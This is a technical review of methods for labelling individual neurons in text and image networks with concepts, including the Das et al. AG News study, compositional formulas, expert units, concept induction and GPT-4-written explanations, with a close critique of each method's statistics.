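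Das and colleagues count 23 neurons as passing, which leaves out the two above 0.05. But running 25 tests at a cut-off of 0.05 raises the chance of false positives, and whether neuron 38 still passes depends on how one corrects for this. The strict Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.002, and neuron 38 fails it by a wide margin. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Its cut-off for neuron 38 is 0.046, so the neuron just passes. Under Bonferroni, the test supports 22 labels, none of them "company, institution".

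The second round is also somewhat circular. The researchers used the same ten target sentences to decide which neurons had passed and to test whether target activations were higher. Selecting neurons for high target activations makes a significant result more likely. This is probably harmless for neurons with $U = 0$, where the separation is complete, but it makes neuron 38's result look even weaker.

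### Rates that contradict the test

The activation rates and the $z$-scores in the second-round table are inconsistent, which neither account discusses but simple arithmetic on the published numbers shows.

For neuron 55, nine of the ten target sentences and two of the ten non-target sentences passed the cut-off. Those two non-target sentences must have activated the neuron more strongly than the one target sentence that did not pass, so $U$ is at least 2. But a $z$-score of $-3.78$ requires $U = 0$.

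More generally, if $a$ target sentences miss a cut-off and $b$ non-target sentences pass it, $U$ is at least $a \times b$, wherever the cut-off lies. Neuron 13 has rates of 80% and 30%, so its $U$ should be at least $2 \times 3 = 6$ and its $z$ no lower than $-3.33$. Of the 20 neurons with $U = 0$, only the five with a target rate of 100% have rates that a single cut-off could produce with that $U$. Neuron 60 has a smaller discrepancy, since its rates of 80% and 20% imply a $U$ of at least 4 and its $z$-score implies 2.

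The chapter defines the non-target rate in two conflicting ways, but this seems unlikely to explain the contradiction. The list of terms defines the rate as the share of inputs without the concept that activate the neuron. In the walkthrough of the image method, Dalal and colleagues define it as the share of *target* images that activate any *other* neuron. If the text study used the second definition, its rates would not measure responses to non-target sentences, and the contradiction would disappear. However, seven neurons in the final table have the Iraq and Gaza label, and each responds to nearly all of its own Iraq sentences, so almost any Iraq sentence would also activate another neuron. The second definition would therefore give rates close to 100%, but the reported rate for most of the seven is 10%.

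More likely, though this is still a guess, the researchers computed the maximum separately for the target and non-target sentences. The strongest of ten non-target sentences would then always reach 80% of its own group's maximum, so the rate could not fall below 10% unless the neuron gave zero for all ten. The tables fit this explanation, since none of the 25 non-target rates in round two is below 10%, even where the test shows complete separation, and only seven of the 53 in round one are zero.

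The non-target rates also look high compared with the group's image results. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), 33% of the non-target images from Google activated the neurons associated with the label "buffet" at all, 12% passed the 20% cut-off, and fewer than 1% passed the 60% cut-off. The text study uses a stricter cut-off of 80%, yet its non-target rates in round two are between 10% and 40%. Text neurons may be less selective than image neurons, but separate maxima would produce the same difference.

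If the guess is right, the target rates are flawed too, because they would measure how evenly the ten target sentences activate the neuron, and a neuron that responded weakly but evenly would pass. The Mann-Whitney results would be unaffected, because they involve no cut-off. Das and colleagues have put their code and result files online, and the 20 second-round activations for a single neuron, such as neuron 55, would be enough to show whether the guess is right.

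### The authors' conclusions

Das and colleagues conclude that labelling neurons with concepts is feasible and effective for text classification. They write that individual neurons in the LSTM respond selectively to meaningful concepts, and that this selectivity is statistically significant for most of the neurons they examined. To their knowledge, they are the first to apply this framework to text, and they take their work as evidence that the framework generalises beyond images.

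Much of this is sound. The researchers derived the labels from AG News items and tested them on sentences written by GPT-4, so they did not merely check the labels against the texts they came from. The GPT-4 sentences include terms such as "blockchain" that did not exist in 2004, when the news items in the paper's examples appeared. A label that predicts a neuron's activations on such sentences describes something about that neuron.

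The 23 significant neurons are a majority of the 25 that were tested (92%), but not of the 53 with labels (43%) or of the whole layer (36%).

They also write that the concepts "in turn influence the network's output". This is plausible for a layer that feeds directly into the class scores, but the experiment only measured activations. To show influence, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by setting a neuron's activation to zero (ablation) and checking whether the classification changes.

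In the chapter, Dalal and colleagues are more cautious and call the findings early evidence. They note that the labels' precision varied more for text than for images, and suggest that text models may spread a concept over many neurons. They list bias in the generated sentences as a limitation. They also leave out the error-margin analysis that the group had done for images, which estimates how likely an input that activates a neuron is to contain the labelled concept. In their 2026 article on the image method, they argue that such an analysis is essential, since a label is of little use if the neuron also responds to many other concepts.

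### Lipids, frameworks and executives

The chapter lists all 53 labels, and some are strange. Four neurons have "oil, lipid", two of them with "monetary_value" added. Three have "stocks, framework", and two have "iraq, corporate_executive". Neuron 46 has "chromatic_color, score, high_status".

Most of these probably come from the dictionary step. In WordNet, the most common sense of "oil" is a greasy liquid, and the next broader category is lipid, which has little to do with news about oil prices. "Framework" most likely comes from "stocks" in the sense of a wooden frame, and "corporate_executive" from "president" in the sense of the head of a company, although a president in news about Iraq is usually a head of state. The "chromatic_color" that accompanies "score" could come from the "Red" in "Red Sox". Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping to WordNet introduced ambiguity but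 do not discuss these cases.

Labels such as "company, institution" and "space, attribute" also consist of a word followed by a broader category. The broader word adds little and can make the label worse. "Attribute" covers almost anything, so a reader learns nothing from it.

These oddities also affect the test results, because GPT-4 wrote the target sentences to match the labels. If it took "oil, lipid" literally, some of those sentences may be about dietary fats, and a neuron that responds to crude oil prices would not respond to them. The two "oil, lipid" neurons scored 60% and 50% in round one, and the three "stocks, framework" neurons scored 30%, 60% and 60%. None of the five passed, which counts against their labels but doesn't show that the neurons lack a clear meaning. All three "stocks, framework" neurons might well pass if their label were changed to "stock market" and the test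 repeated.

The failure therefore affects some categories more than others. Oil and stocks are common topics in business news, and both got bad labels from the dictionary. This may partly explain why only three Business labels reached the final 25.

### Iraq, or world news?

The 25 labels that passed both rounds fall into four groups:

| Topic of the label | Neurons | Matching AG News category |
|---|---|---|
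| Iraq and Gaza | 7 | World |
| Sport ("league", "game", "activity" and similar) | 7 | Sports |
| Software (6) and space (2) | 8 | Sci/Tech |
| Companies | 3 | Business |

The network sorts texts into four categories, and the labels fall into the same four. The labels of all seven Iraq and Gaza neurons contain the same three words, in varying order. The neurons may therefore be responding to the categories, and the labels may just be typical words from each.

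The labelling procedure can give a neuron a label that is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all World news, and that 300 of the 1,900 World texts in the test set mention Iraq and 60 mention Indonesia, while the other categories hardly mention either. "Iraq" then ranks near the top by TF-IDF, and the comparison with the negative set doesn't remove it, because that set contains only Sports, Business and Sci/Tech texts. The neuron is labelled "Iraq" even though it responds just as strongly to news about Indonesia.

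The generated sentences cannot expose the mistake. The chapter prints two non-target sentences for neuron 1, one of the Iraq and Gaza neurons. They are about an AI system for weather prediction and a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, so neither is World news. Similarly, neuron 55's non-target sentences, about the retailer and the diplomats, are not Sci/Tech news. If the unprinted sentences are similar, a neuron that responds to all World news would separate the two groups as well as one that responds only to Iraq and Gaza. Complete separation between clear examples of different categories is unsurprising in a classifier with 90% accuracy.

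What is missing is a control: World news that mentions neither Iraq nor Gaza. Since the chapter's target sentences for neuron 1 describe a car bomb and an airstrike, the neuron might also respond to armed conflict anywhere. The following texts would distinguish the three possibilities:

| Test text | If the neuron responds to Iraq and Gaza | If it responds to armed conflict | If it responds to World news |
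|---|---|---|---|
| A car bomb explodes in Baghdad | active | active | active |
| A car bomb explodes in Bogotá | inactive | active | active |
| Indonesia elects a president | inactive | inactive | active |
| Iraq's footballers win a qualifying match | active | inactive | inactive |
| A drug trial starts in Chicago | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The printed sentences resemble only the first and last rows, where all three columns agree. Real neurons would probably fall somewhere in between, for example responding strongly to Baghdad and moderately to Bogotá, and the test would show that too.

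Companies turn up in every category, including in stories about software launches and football sponsorship deals. If the company neurons (38, 52 and 62) responded to companies, they should separate sentences with companies from sentences without them in any category. The separation was weak, as we would expect if they respond to business news instead and the label is a poor guide. But GPT-4 may also have mentioned companies in the non-target sentences (the drug trial sentence for neuron 1 is about a pharmaceutical company), which would weaken the separation even for a perfect company detector.

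Some labels are narrower than a category. Two of the eight Sci/Tech neurons have labels about space, and the other six have labels about software. If every Sci/Tech neuron responded equally to all Sci/Tech news, its strongest texts would favour one of these topics only by chance. Chance could still explain the difference, because a neuron with an unusually high maximum may have only a few texts in its positive set. Neuron 11 also has a narrow label, "freestyle, race, thorpe", presumably after the swimmer Ian Thorpe, but the label failed, and none of its first-round sentences passed the cut-off.

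The researchers could test this with their existing sentences, by running neuron 37's target sentences about space through the software neurons and the software neurons' target sentences through neuron 37. If neuron 55 responds as strongly to a sentence about a space probe as to one about a code repository, "software" is the wrong label. The Iraq and Gaza neurons would need new sentences, because no label in the list covers any other part of the world.

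The distinction matters for the uses Dalal and colleagues propose, such as checking whether a model relies on irrelevant or sensitive features like named entities. Seven neurons labelled "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad" look like a clear case of such reliance. An engineer might mask Middle Eastern place names in the training data, and then find seven neurons that do the same job as before but are labelled with the names of other countries.

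## Concept labels from the text, a dictionary or a knowledge base

Das and colleagues drew labels such as "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad" only from nouns with high TF-IDF weights in a neuron's positive texts and an entry in WordNet, so no neuron could get a label like "violence in Iraq, but not football". Other researchers have drawn candidates from phrases in the texts, logical combinations of words, sentences sorted by word sense, and Wikipedia's categories. The first three approaches date from 2019 and 2020 and used text networks. The Wikipedia method, which Das and colleagues adapted, was developed for images.

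### Phrases from the top sentences

Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, labelled neurons in convolutional networks that read text character by character. They trained classifiers on AG News, on Yelp reviews (positive or negative) and on DBpedia, whose categories include company, athlete and village. They treated each filter as a neuron. A filter gives one value at each position in a text, and the neuron's activation for that text is the mean of these values.

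For each neuron, the researchers took the ten training sentences that activated it most. A parser split each sentence into its grammatical parts, and every part became a candidate label. "John hit the balls" gives the four words, the phrases "the balls" and "hit the balls", and the whole sentence. Another program split the words into morphemes, such as "ball" and "s".

The researchers then repeated each candidate until the result was as long as an average training sentence ("the ball the ball the ball ...") and ran it through the network. The degree of alignment between neuron $u$ and candidate $c$ is the activation on this repeated text $r_c$:

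$$\mathrm{DoA}_{u,c} = a_u(r_c)$$

The three candidates with the highest values became a neuron's label. One neuron got "soft", "software" and "wi", and another got the years 1999, 1969 and 1992.

Counting words would be simpler, but when Na and colleagues tried this with pointwise mutual information, it favoured long phrases. The measure compares a candidate's frequency in the top ten sentences with its frequency in the whole corpus. If "software" occurs in 8 of the top ten and in 3,000 of the 120,000 AG News training texts, it is 32 times as common in the top ten as in the corpus (0.8 divided by 0.025). A long phrase that occurs in only one training text, which happens to be in the top ten, is 12,000 times as common there, so it scores much higher. The bias appeared even in the earliest layers, where a filter covers too few characters to detect a long phrase. Deleting a candidate and measuring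 the drop in activation had a similar bias, because deleting "hit the ball" also deletes "hit".

Repetition makes all the inputs equally long, but it biases the ranking towards short candidates. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 at one position in every "software", 2 at one position in every separate "soft", and 0 everywhere else. With a space after each copy, "software" repeats every nine characters and "soft" every five. The mean activations are $3/9 = 0.33$ and $2/5 = 0.40$, so "soft" ranks first even though "software" activates the neuron more strongly.

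A more basic objection is that repeated phrases are unlike real writing. "The ball the ball", for example, contains the sequence "ball the", which is rare in ordinary English. The network never had to process such texts in training, so a neuron's strong response to them may be a poor guide to how it responds to news articles.

To check the labels, Na and colleagues defined a neuron's selectivity as

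$$\mathrm{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_{s \in S} a_u(s) - \min_{s \in S} a_u(s)}$$

where $\mu_+$ is the mean activation on texts with the neuron's concepts, $\mu_-$ is the mean on training sentences with none of them, and $S$ is the set of all training sentences. If activations on the training sentences run from 0 to 1, and the mean is 0.3 with the concepts and 0.1 without, selectivity is 0.2. If repeated text gives a mean of 0.9, selectivity on repeated text is 0.8.

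In every dataset, selectivity was highest for repeated text. It was lower for a single copy of the concept and for ordinary training sentences containing it, and close to zero for random sentences. The result for repeated text is almost guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen concepts whose repeated text strongly activated the neurons. The result for ordinary sentences is better evidence, but it has the same weakness as the test of the Iraq neurons, because a neuron that responded to all Sci/Tech news would also look selective for "software". For a rare phrase, the few sentences that contain it may be the ones the label came from.

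Na and colleagues also report that more than 90% of the neurons in every layer are interpretable. They count a neuron as interpretable unless its top sentences activate it more strongly than the repeated concepts do. This test is easy to pass. If a neuron responds to "software", a text with twenty copies of the word should activate it more strongly than a sentence with one.

The method can only label neurons with words, phrases or parts of words, so it misses other patterns. For example, the sentences that most activated one neuron in a translation network shared a heavy use of commas, but no candidate label could express this. A neuron in one of the classifiers responded to sentences with a similar tone but few shared words, and its label included "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place". A reader can guess the tone from these phrases, but the method does not identify it.

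In the last layer of the AG News classifier, the number of neurons with a given concept correlated at 0.73 with the concept's frequency in the training texts and at 0.49 with the concept's effect on the classifier's error. We can therefore expect duplicate labels for common topics, which helps to explain why seven neurons have the same Iraq and Gaza label.

### Logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) label neurons with formulas that use AND, OR and NOT. Each formula is either true or false of a given text, which avoids the ambiguity of word lists.

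They treat each neuron as either active or inactive on a text, and their ReLU neurons count as active when the activation is above zero. They score a formula by intersection over union (IoU), as Bau and colleagues did, but count texts instead of pixels. The IoU is the number of texts that both activate the neuron and fit the formula, divided by the number that do at least one.

There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use a beam search. It scores every single concept and keeps the best ten. It then combines each of those with every concept, keeps the ten best results, and continues until the formulas reach a maximum length. Here is one path through such a search, with invented counts for a neuron that 200 news items activate:

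| Formula | Texts that fit it | Of these, texts that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| iraq | 180 | 120 | 120/260 = 0.46 |
| iraq OR baghdad | 200 | 136 | 136/264 = 0.52 |
| (iraq OR baghdad) AND NOT football | 175 | 135 | 135/240 = 0.56 |

The last formula is more informative than "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad" because it excludes a kind of text that mentions Iraq but does not activate the neuron. The search can miss a good combination whose parts score badly on their own, because they drop out of the top ten before the search combines them.

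Mu and Andreas applied this to natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Their network encoded both sentences with a bidirectional LSTM, and they labelled neurons in its 1,024-unit last hidden layer. The probe texts were 10,000 sentence pairs. The basic concepts were the 2,000 most common words and a set of grammatical tags, each counted separately for premise and hypothesis, plus four levels of word overlap between the two sentences. An extra operator extended a word to its five nearest neighbours in word-embedding space. Mu and Andreas left out neurons that activated on fewer than 500 pairs.

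Many neurons follow crude rules. Unit 15 responds when the hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", or when it contains "sits" and the premise does not, and its weights favour "contradiction". Another neuron responds when "man" occurs in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a third when the two sentences share most of their words. Such cues often predict the right answer in this dataset but have little to do with reasoning.

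A formula can get a high IoU by chance if it fits most inputs and the neuron is often active. Of the example neurons that Mu and Andreas print for this task, unit 473 has the highest IoU, 0.586, but they call its function unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the hypothesis, which must be true of almost every pair. Suppose a formula fits 95% of the pairs and a neuron is independently active on 60%. They coincide on 57% of the pairs, and at least one of them applies to 98%, so the IoU is 0.58 by chance. An IoU of 0.24 for a rare concept can be much better evidence of a connection, so each score should be compared with its chance value.

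Longer formulas scored higher, and the scores were still rising at a length of 30. This is partly automatic, because the search can keep a shorter formula if no longer one beats it. Mu and Andreas also scored the formulas on the same 10,000 pairs they used for the search, so some of the later additions may only fit chance patterns in those pairs.

The same doubt applies to the apparent specialisation of the neurons. Only 39% of labels belonged to just one neuron when each label was a single concept, compared with 86% with up to three concepts, 96% with five and 100% with ten. Longer formulas would probably give the seven Iraq and Gaza neurons seven different labels. But two neurons that do the same job will also get different formulas if their activations differ on a few texts, so finding out which differences are real would require new texts.

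Mu and Andreas found that the better a label fit a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be on the sentence pairs that activated it. The correlation between IoU and accuracy was −0.60, compared with 0.31 in an image network. Their explanation is that objects are relevant to recognising a scene, whereas a short rule about words can only be a shortcut in a task that requires reasoning. Topic classification probably falls between these two cases, because words like "software" are legitimate evidence for Sci/Tech.

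The most practical result is a set of "copy-paste" adversarial examples, which are inputs that the researchers edited by hand, guided by the labels, to make the network go wrong:

| Label, in short | Edit | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" in the hypothesis | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | changes from "follows" to "neither" | changes from "follows" to "contradicts" |
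| couch and similar words in the hypothesis | "near a couch" added to "5 women sit around a table" | changes from "follows" to "neither" | changes from "follows" to "contradicts" |
| "sitting" only in the hypothesis | premise no longer mentions that a woman is reaching into a golf hole, so she may be sitting | changes from "contradicts" to "neither" | stays at "contradicts" |

The researchers used the labels to find real mistakes, but these are a handful of selected cases and don't give a success rate. They also don't show that the labelled neuron caused the mistake, because the word "nobody" can affect the output through any of the 1,024 neurons. Mu and Andreas warn against treating labels as causal proof, and add that a feature missing from the annotations can never appear in a label.

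### Word senses as detection tasks

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) start from sentences in which one keyword is already tagged with its WordNet sense. This avoids the kind of guess that probably produced the label "oil, lipid". The sentences come from OneSec, an existing dataset whose annotations are somewhat unreliable.

The researchers used these sentences to make 1,641 detection tasks, each with 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and 100 to 1,000 negative ones. In 1,344 tasks, the positive sentences use a word in a particular sense and the negative ones don't contain the word. In the other 297, which they call homograph tasks, both groups contain the word, but in different senses. For example, "chair" may mean a seat in one group and a professorship in the other.

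They take a neuron's highest value over all tokens as its activation for a sentence, and treat the neuron as a classifier for each task. Its score is average precision. To compute it, one ranks the sentences by activation, goes down the list, notes at each positive sentence what share of the sentences so far are positive, and takes the mean of these shares. If three positive and three negative sentences come out in the order positive, positive, negative, positive, negative, negative, then

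$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{3}{4}\right) = 0.92$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 if half the sentences are positive. The score depends only on the order, so a neuron's high baseline doesn't affect it, and one garbled text with a huge activation can't shift a cut-off as it does under the 80% rule.

The output is a table with a score for every neuron on every task. Suau and colleagues use it to find the best neurons for each concept, which they call "expert units". One can also use the table to label a given neuron with its highest-scoring concept, though the best of 1,641 concepts may still be a bad fit.

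They applied the procedure to ten pretrained transformers, none of which was a news classifier. In the large version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, almost every word-sense concept had at least one neuron with an average precision above 0.90. The median concept had seven neurons above 0.95. The best of 221,184 neurons may score well partly by chance, but with at least 200 sentences per task, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a score of 0.95.

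What these neurons detect is less certain. If the negative sentences never contain the word "chair", a neuron that responds to the word in any sense gets a perfect score. Only the homograph tasks separate meaning from spelling, and the best scores on those varied widely. Suau and colleagues set very strict thresholds for counting a concept, 0.997 for the ordinary tasks and 0.985 for the homograph tasks. RoBERTa-large passed 197 of the 1,344 ordinary tasks (15%) but only 15 of the 297 homograph tasks (5%), despite the lower threshold. In these models, a single neuron recognises a word much better than it recognises the word's meaning. A test of "oil" neurons in a news classifier would therefore need negative sentences that use "oil" in another sense, such as cooking oil.

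Groups of neurons seem to separate word senses better than single neurons do. Suau and colleagues took the best 1% of neurons for each concept and measured the overlap between these sets, again as intersection over union. "Chair" in the sense of a seat overlapped most with "table" (0.46) and "bed" (0.36). Excluding the homograph task for "chair" itself, the professorship sense overlapped most with "fellow" (0.37) and "director" (0.30). The network evidently distinguishes the two senses, even though few single neurons do so cleanly.

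This study also comes closer than the others to comparing architectures, since it puts the same sentences through BERT-style models and GPT-2. In GPT-2 large, the wide middle layer of the feed-forward step, where Feldhus and Kopf locate neurons, acquired more than ten times as many concepts as either of the two narrower layers that Suau and colleagues examined. The middle layer has four times as many neurons as each of those, so size explains only part of the difference. Size also complicates comparisons between models. GPT-2 large passed 202 ordinary tasks and GPT-2 small only 24, but the large model has five times as many neurons to choose from. BERT-large passed 101 tasks and RoBERTa-large 197, although they have equally many neurons, so that difference must come from something else, such as the training data.

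Suau and colleagues report that models which acquire more concepts also do better on standard language benchmarks, with a mean squared correlation of 0.833. This is weak evidence, because they chose the two thresholds to maximise the correlation and calculated it from at most five models.

They also tested whether the neurons influence GPT-2 large's output, by holding the best neurons for a concept at the values they typically have when the concept is present. With "Once upon a time" as the opening, holding 40 "bird" neurons produced a text about treasures and a horse. Holding 60 produced a text that mentioned house sparrows, and holding 200 produced "bird bird bird". These are single examples from a text generator, but they suggest that average precision finds neurons that affect the output as well as track the concept.

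### Concept induction over Wikipedia classes

The three text methods treat concepts as unrelated. The image method of Dalal and colleagues uses a hierarchy of Wikipedia classes, and concept induction searches for the class that best separates a neuron's positive images $P$ from its negative images $N$. These two sets are formed with the usual 80% and 20% cut-offs. The third input is a knowledge base $K$, which contains the class hierarchy and the facts about each image.

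The facts are the objects that annotators marked in the images. In an earlier example from Dalal and colleagues, an image has "door" among its objects, and the software links this object to the Wikipedia class "door" because the names match exactly.

The search looks for a class expression $E$ (a class or a combination of classes) such that $K$ implies $E(p)$ for every image $p$ in $P$, and does not imply $E(q)$ for any image $q$ in $N$. Usually no expression manages this, so a program called ECII returns the best approximations and ranks them by coverage:

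$$\mathrm{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

The symbol $\models$ means "implies". Coverage is simply the share of images that the expression puts on the right side. With 10 positive and 190 negative images, an expression that fits 8 of the positive ones and 5 of the negative ones has a coverage of

$$\frac{8 + 185}{200} = 0.965$$

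An expression that fits no image scores $(0 + 190)/200 = 0.95$, only 0.015 below the good label, because most of the images are negative. Intersection over union would separate the two clearly, with scores of $8/15 = 0.53$ for the good label and 0 for the empty one.

Among the 50 active neurons in the network that Dalal and colleagues studied, coverage ranged from 0.961 to 1.000. The researchers then tested each label on images from a web search and, as in the AG News study, required a target activation rate of at least 80% to confirm it. Neuron 60, labelled "paper_towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its 87 target images activated it. Neuron 28, labelled "flooring, fluorescent_tube", had a coverage of 1.000 but a target activation rate of 38%. Average coverage was about 0.99 both for the 20 neurons with confirmed labels and for the other 30, so it was practically useless for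 predicting which labels would be confirmed.

Neuron 60 may hardly respond to web images at all, so its label may not be the only problem. GPT-4 labelled it "Kitchen", and fewer than 1% of kitchen images activated it. Web images can differ from the photographs used for labelling. Dalal and colleagues found that most of the web images of crosswalks that failed to activate a crosswalk neuron were computer-generated.

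A hierarchy is attractive for text because it can generalise. If some of a neuron's positive texts mention Baghdad and others Mosul, a knowledge base that lists both under cities in Iraq could supply a label that none of the texts contains. But matching by name would be riskier than it is for "door", because "Jordan" may be a country or a basketball player. Das and colleagues left the logical search out of their text version, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

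### Three sources of labels for one network

Dalal and colleagues labelled the same neurons in two other ways. The first was CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP, a model that places images and words in a common space. From 20,000 common English words, it chooses the one whose similarity to the images most closely follows the neuron's activations. For the second, the researchers gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in the positive images and in a sample of the negative ones, and asked what distinguished the two groups. They sampled the negative images because the full negative sets were much larger than the positive ones and did not fit in the prompt.

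| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | about 2 million classes | 20,000 words | unrestricted |
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different labels among these | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons that also passed a Mann-Whitney test on new images | 19 | 8 | 25 |

The last entry for GPT-4 may be one too low. One of its two failures has a $z$-score of −2.4 and a printed $p$-value of 0.164, but that score corresponds to a $p$-value of about 0.016.

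GPT-4 ranks first by number of neurons, but Dalal and colleagues rank concept induction highest, mainly because it produced more distinct labels. This ranking has some merit. The network sorts images into ten scenes, such as bathroom, bedroom, kitchen and street, and 22 of GPT-4's 27 confirmed labels name or closely paraphrase these scenes, as in "Bathroom Interior". An engineer who already knows the output categories learns little from such labels. Concept induction mostly named objects, partly because its input consisted of annotated objects.

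The object labels may be too narrow, though. For neuron 62, the target activation rate was 21% with concept induction's label, "sideboard", and 95% with GPT-4's label, "Dining Room". For neuron 20, it was 6% with "fire_hydrant" and 69% with "Street Scene". These neurons seem to respond to scenes, and concept induction labelled each with a single object typical of its scene. The same error was suspected in the AG News study, where "Iraq" might stand for all World news, but here a broader label was available for comparison.

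As in the AG News study, the confirmation rule ignores non-target images, and it is probably even more lenient than the article indicates. According to the captions, an image counts as activating the neuron only if the activation exceeds 80% of the maximum, but another table gives the same percentages for any activation above zero. In that table, 85% of non-target images activate neuron 43, labelled "central_reservation", above zero, and only 3% activate it above 60% of the maximum, so the 85% cannot refer to an 80% cut-off.

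A neuron that responds a little to most images can therefore pass with almost any label. Four neurons had confirmed labels from all three sources:

| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | night_table | dresser | Bedroom |
| 18 | slope | dining | Outdoor Scenery |
| 43 | central_reservation | highways | Outdoor Urban Scene |
| 49 | footboard, chain | bedroom | Bedroom |

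For neurons 3, 43 and 49, the labels describe the same kind of scene, which makes them more credible than a label from one source would be. The labels for neuron 18 contradict each other, and between 70% and 74% of non-target images activated it, yet all three labels also passed the Mann-Whitney test. The test doesn't resolve the contradiction because it compares a label's images only with images for other labels from the same source. For example, it compared images for "dining" with images of bathrooms and highways, but not with images of outdoor scenery.

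Dalal and colleagues also cite a test of the whole layer in support of concept induction. For each concept, they trained a classifier on all 64 activations to recognise images with that concept. The linear version had a mean accuracy of 91.5% for the 69 concepts from concept induction, 91.6% for the 22 from CLIP-Dissect and 87.6% for the 21 from GPT-4. They point out that the best 22 from concept induction reach 96.0%, but this comparison is unfair because it uses the best third of one list and the whole of another.

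Dalal and colleagues also asked workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to assess how meaningful the explanations were. Human-written explanations came out best, and GPT-4's were easier to understand than those from concept induction. For neuron 36, for example, GPT-4 gave "Bathroom" and concept induction gave "tap, crapper". These ratings measure whether a label makes sense to a reader, not whether it fits the neuron. "Living Room" is clear, but the test for neuron 14 found no significant difference between living rooms and other scenes.

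## Concept labels written by a language model

Dalal and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of concept induction, but they could give it only lists of the objects in each image. With a text network, researchers can give a language model the texts themselves and accept any phrase as a label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) labelled all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL this way in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, though GPT-2 XL generates text rather than classifying it.

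### Explain, simulate, correlate

The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most. They gave GPT-4 the tokens of these texts, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked for a short description of what activates the neuron. They then gave GPT-4 the description and a text without activations, and had it predict each token's activation. In this second role GPT-4 is called the simulator. Its prediction is an average weighted by probability, so if it assigns 70% to 10 and 30% to 0, the predicted activation is 7.

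The description's score is the correlation between the actual activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose the description is "technology companies and software" and the text has five tokens:

| | Intel | updates | software | for | hospitals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
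| Actual activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulated activation | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The differences from the mean are $(-2, 0, 6, -2, -2)$ for the actual activations and $(2, -3, 7, -3, -3)$ for the simulated ones, so

$$r = \frac{-4 + 0 + 42 + 6 + 6}{\sqrt{48 \cdot 80}} = \frac{50}{61.97} = 0.81$$

Half the description is wrong, since "Intel" does not activate the neuron at all. The score is still high because agreement on the one strong token outweighs the mistake.

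Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL ran, and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. The score is 1 if the predictions don't change, and 0 if they change as much as they would with the neuron fixed at its mean activation. This score took a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

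OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Scores were lower for later layers and larger models, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. These results are from 2023, with an early version of GPT-4.

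### Testing the best descriptions

OpenAI says a score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 they counted with scores of at least 0.8.

GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. On average, 64% of these activated the neuron (the target activation rate). The opposite error occurs when text activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description. To measure this, GPT-3.5 judged token sequences from a large corpus that had activated the neuron, and only 50% fitted the description (the concept share). The F1 score, which combines the two rates, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 when descriptions were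 paired with random neurons.

In one error, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday". In another, a neuron whose description was about the word "most" and comparison responded to "for most people" but not to "the most talented artist".

Huang and colleagues explain how such a neuron can get a high score. Each score came from only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but only "2000" activates the neuron. The top excerpts then all contain "2000", and the mistake shows only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. A test that deliberately samples both years reveals the mistake immediately.

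They count any activation above zero, and this low cut-off makes the concept share look somewhat worse than a higher one might. A neuron that responds strongly to weekdays and faintly to hundreds of other words could have a low concept share even if its high correlation is warranted. The cut-off does not explain the shortfall in the target activation rate, because a third of the target texts produced no activation above zero.

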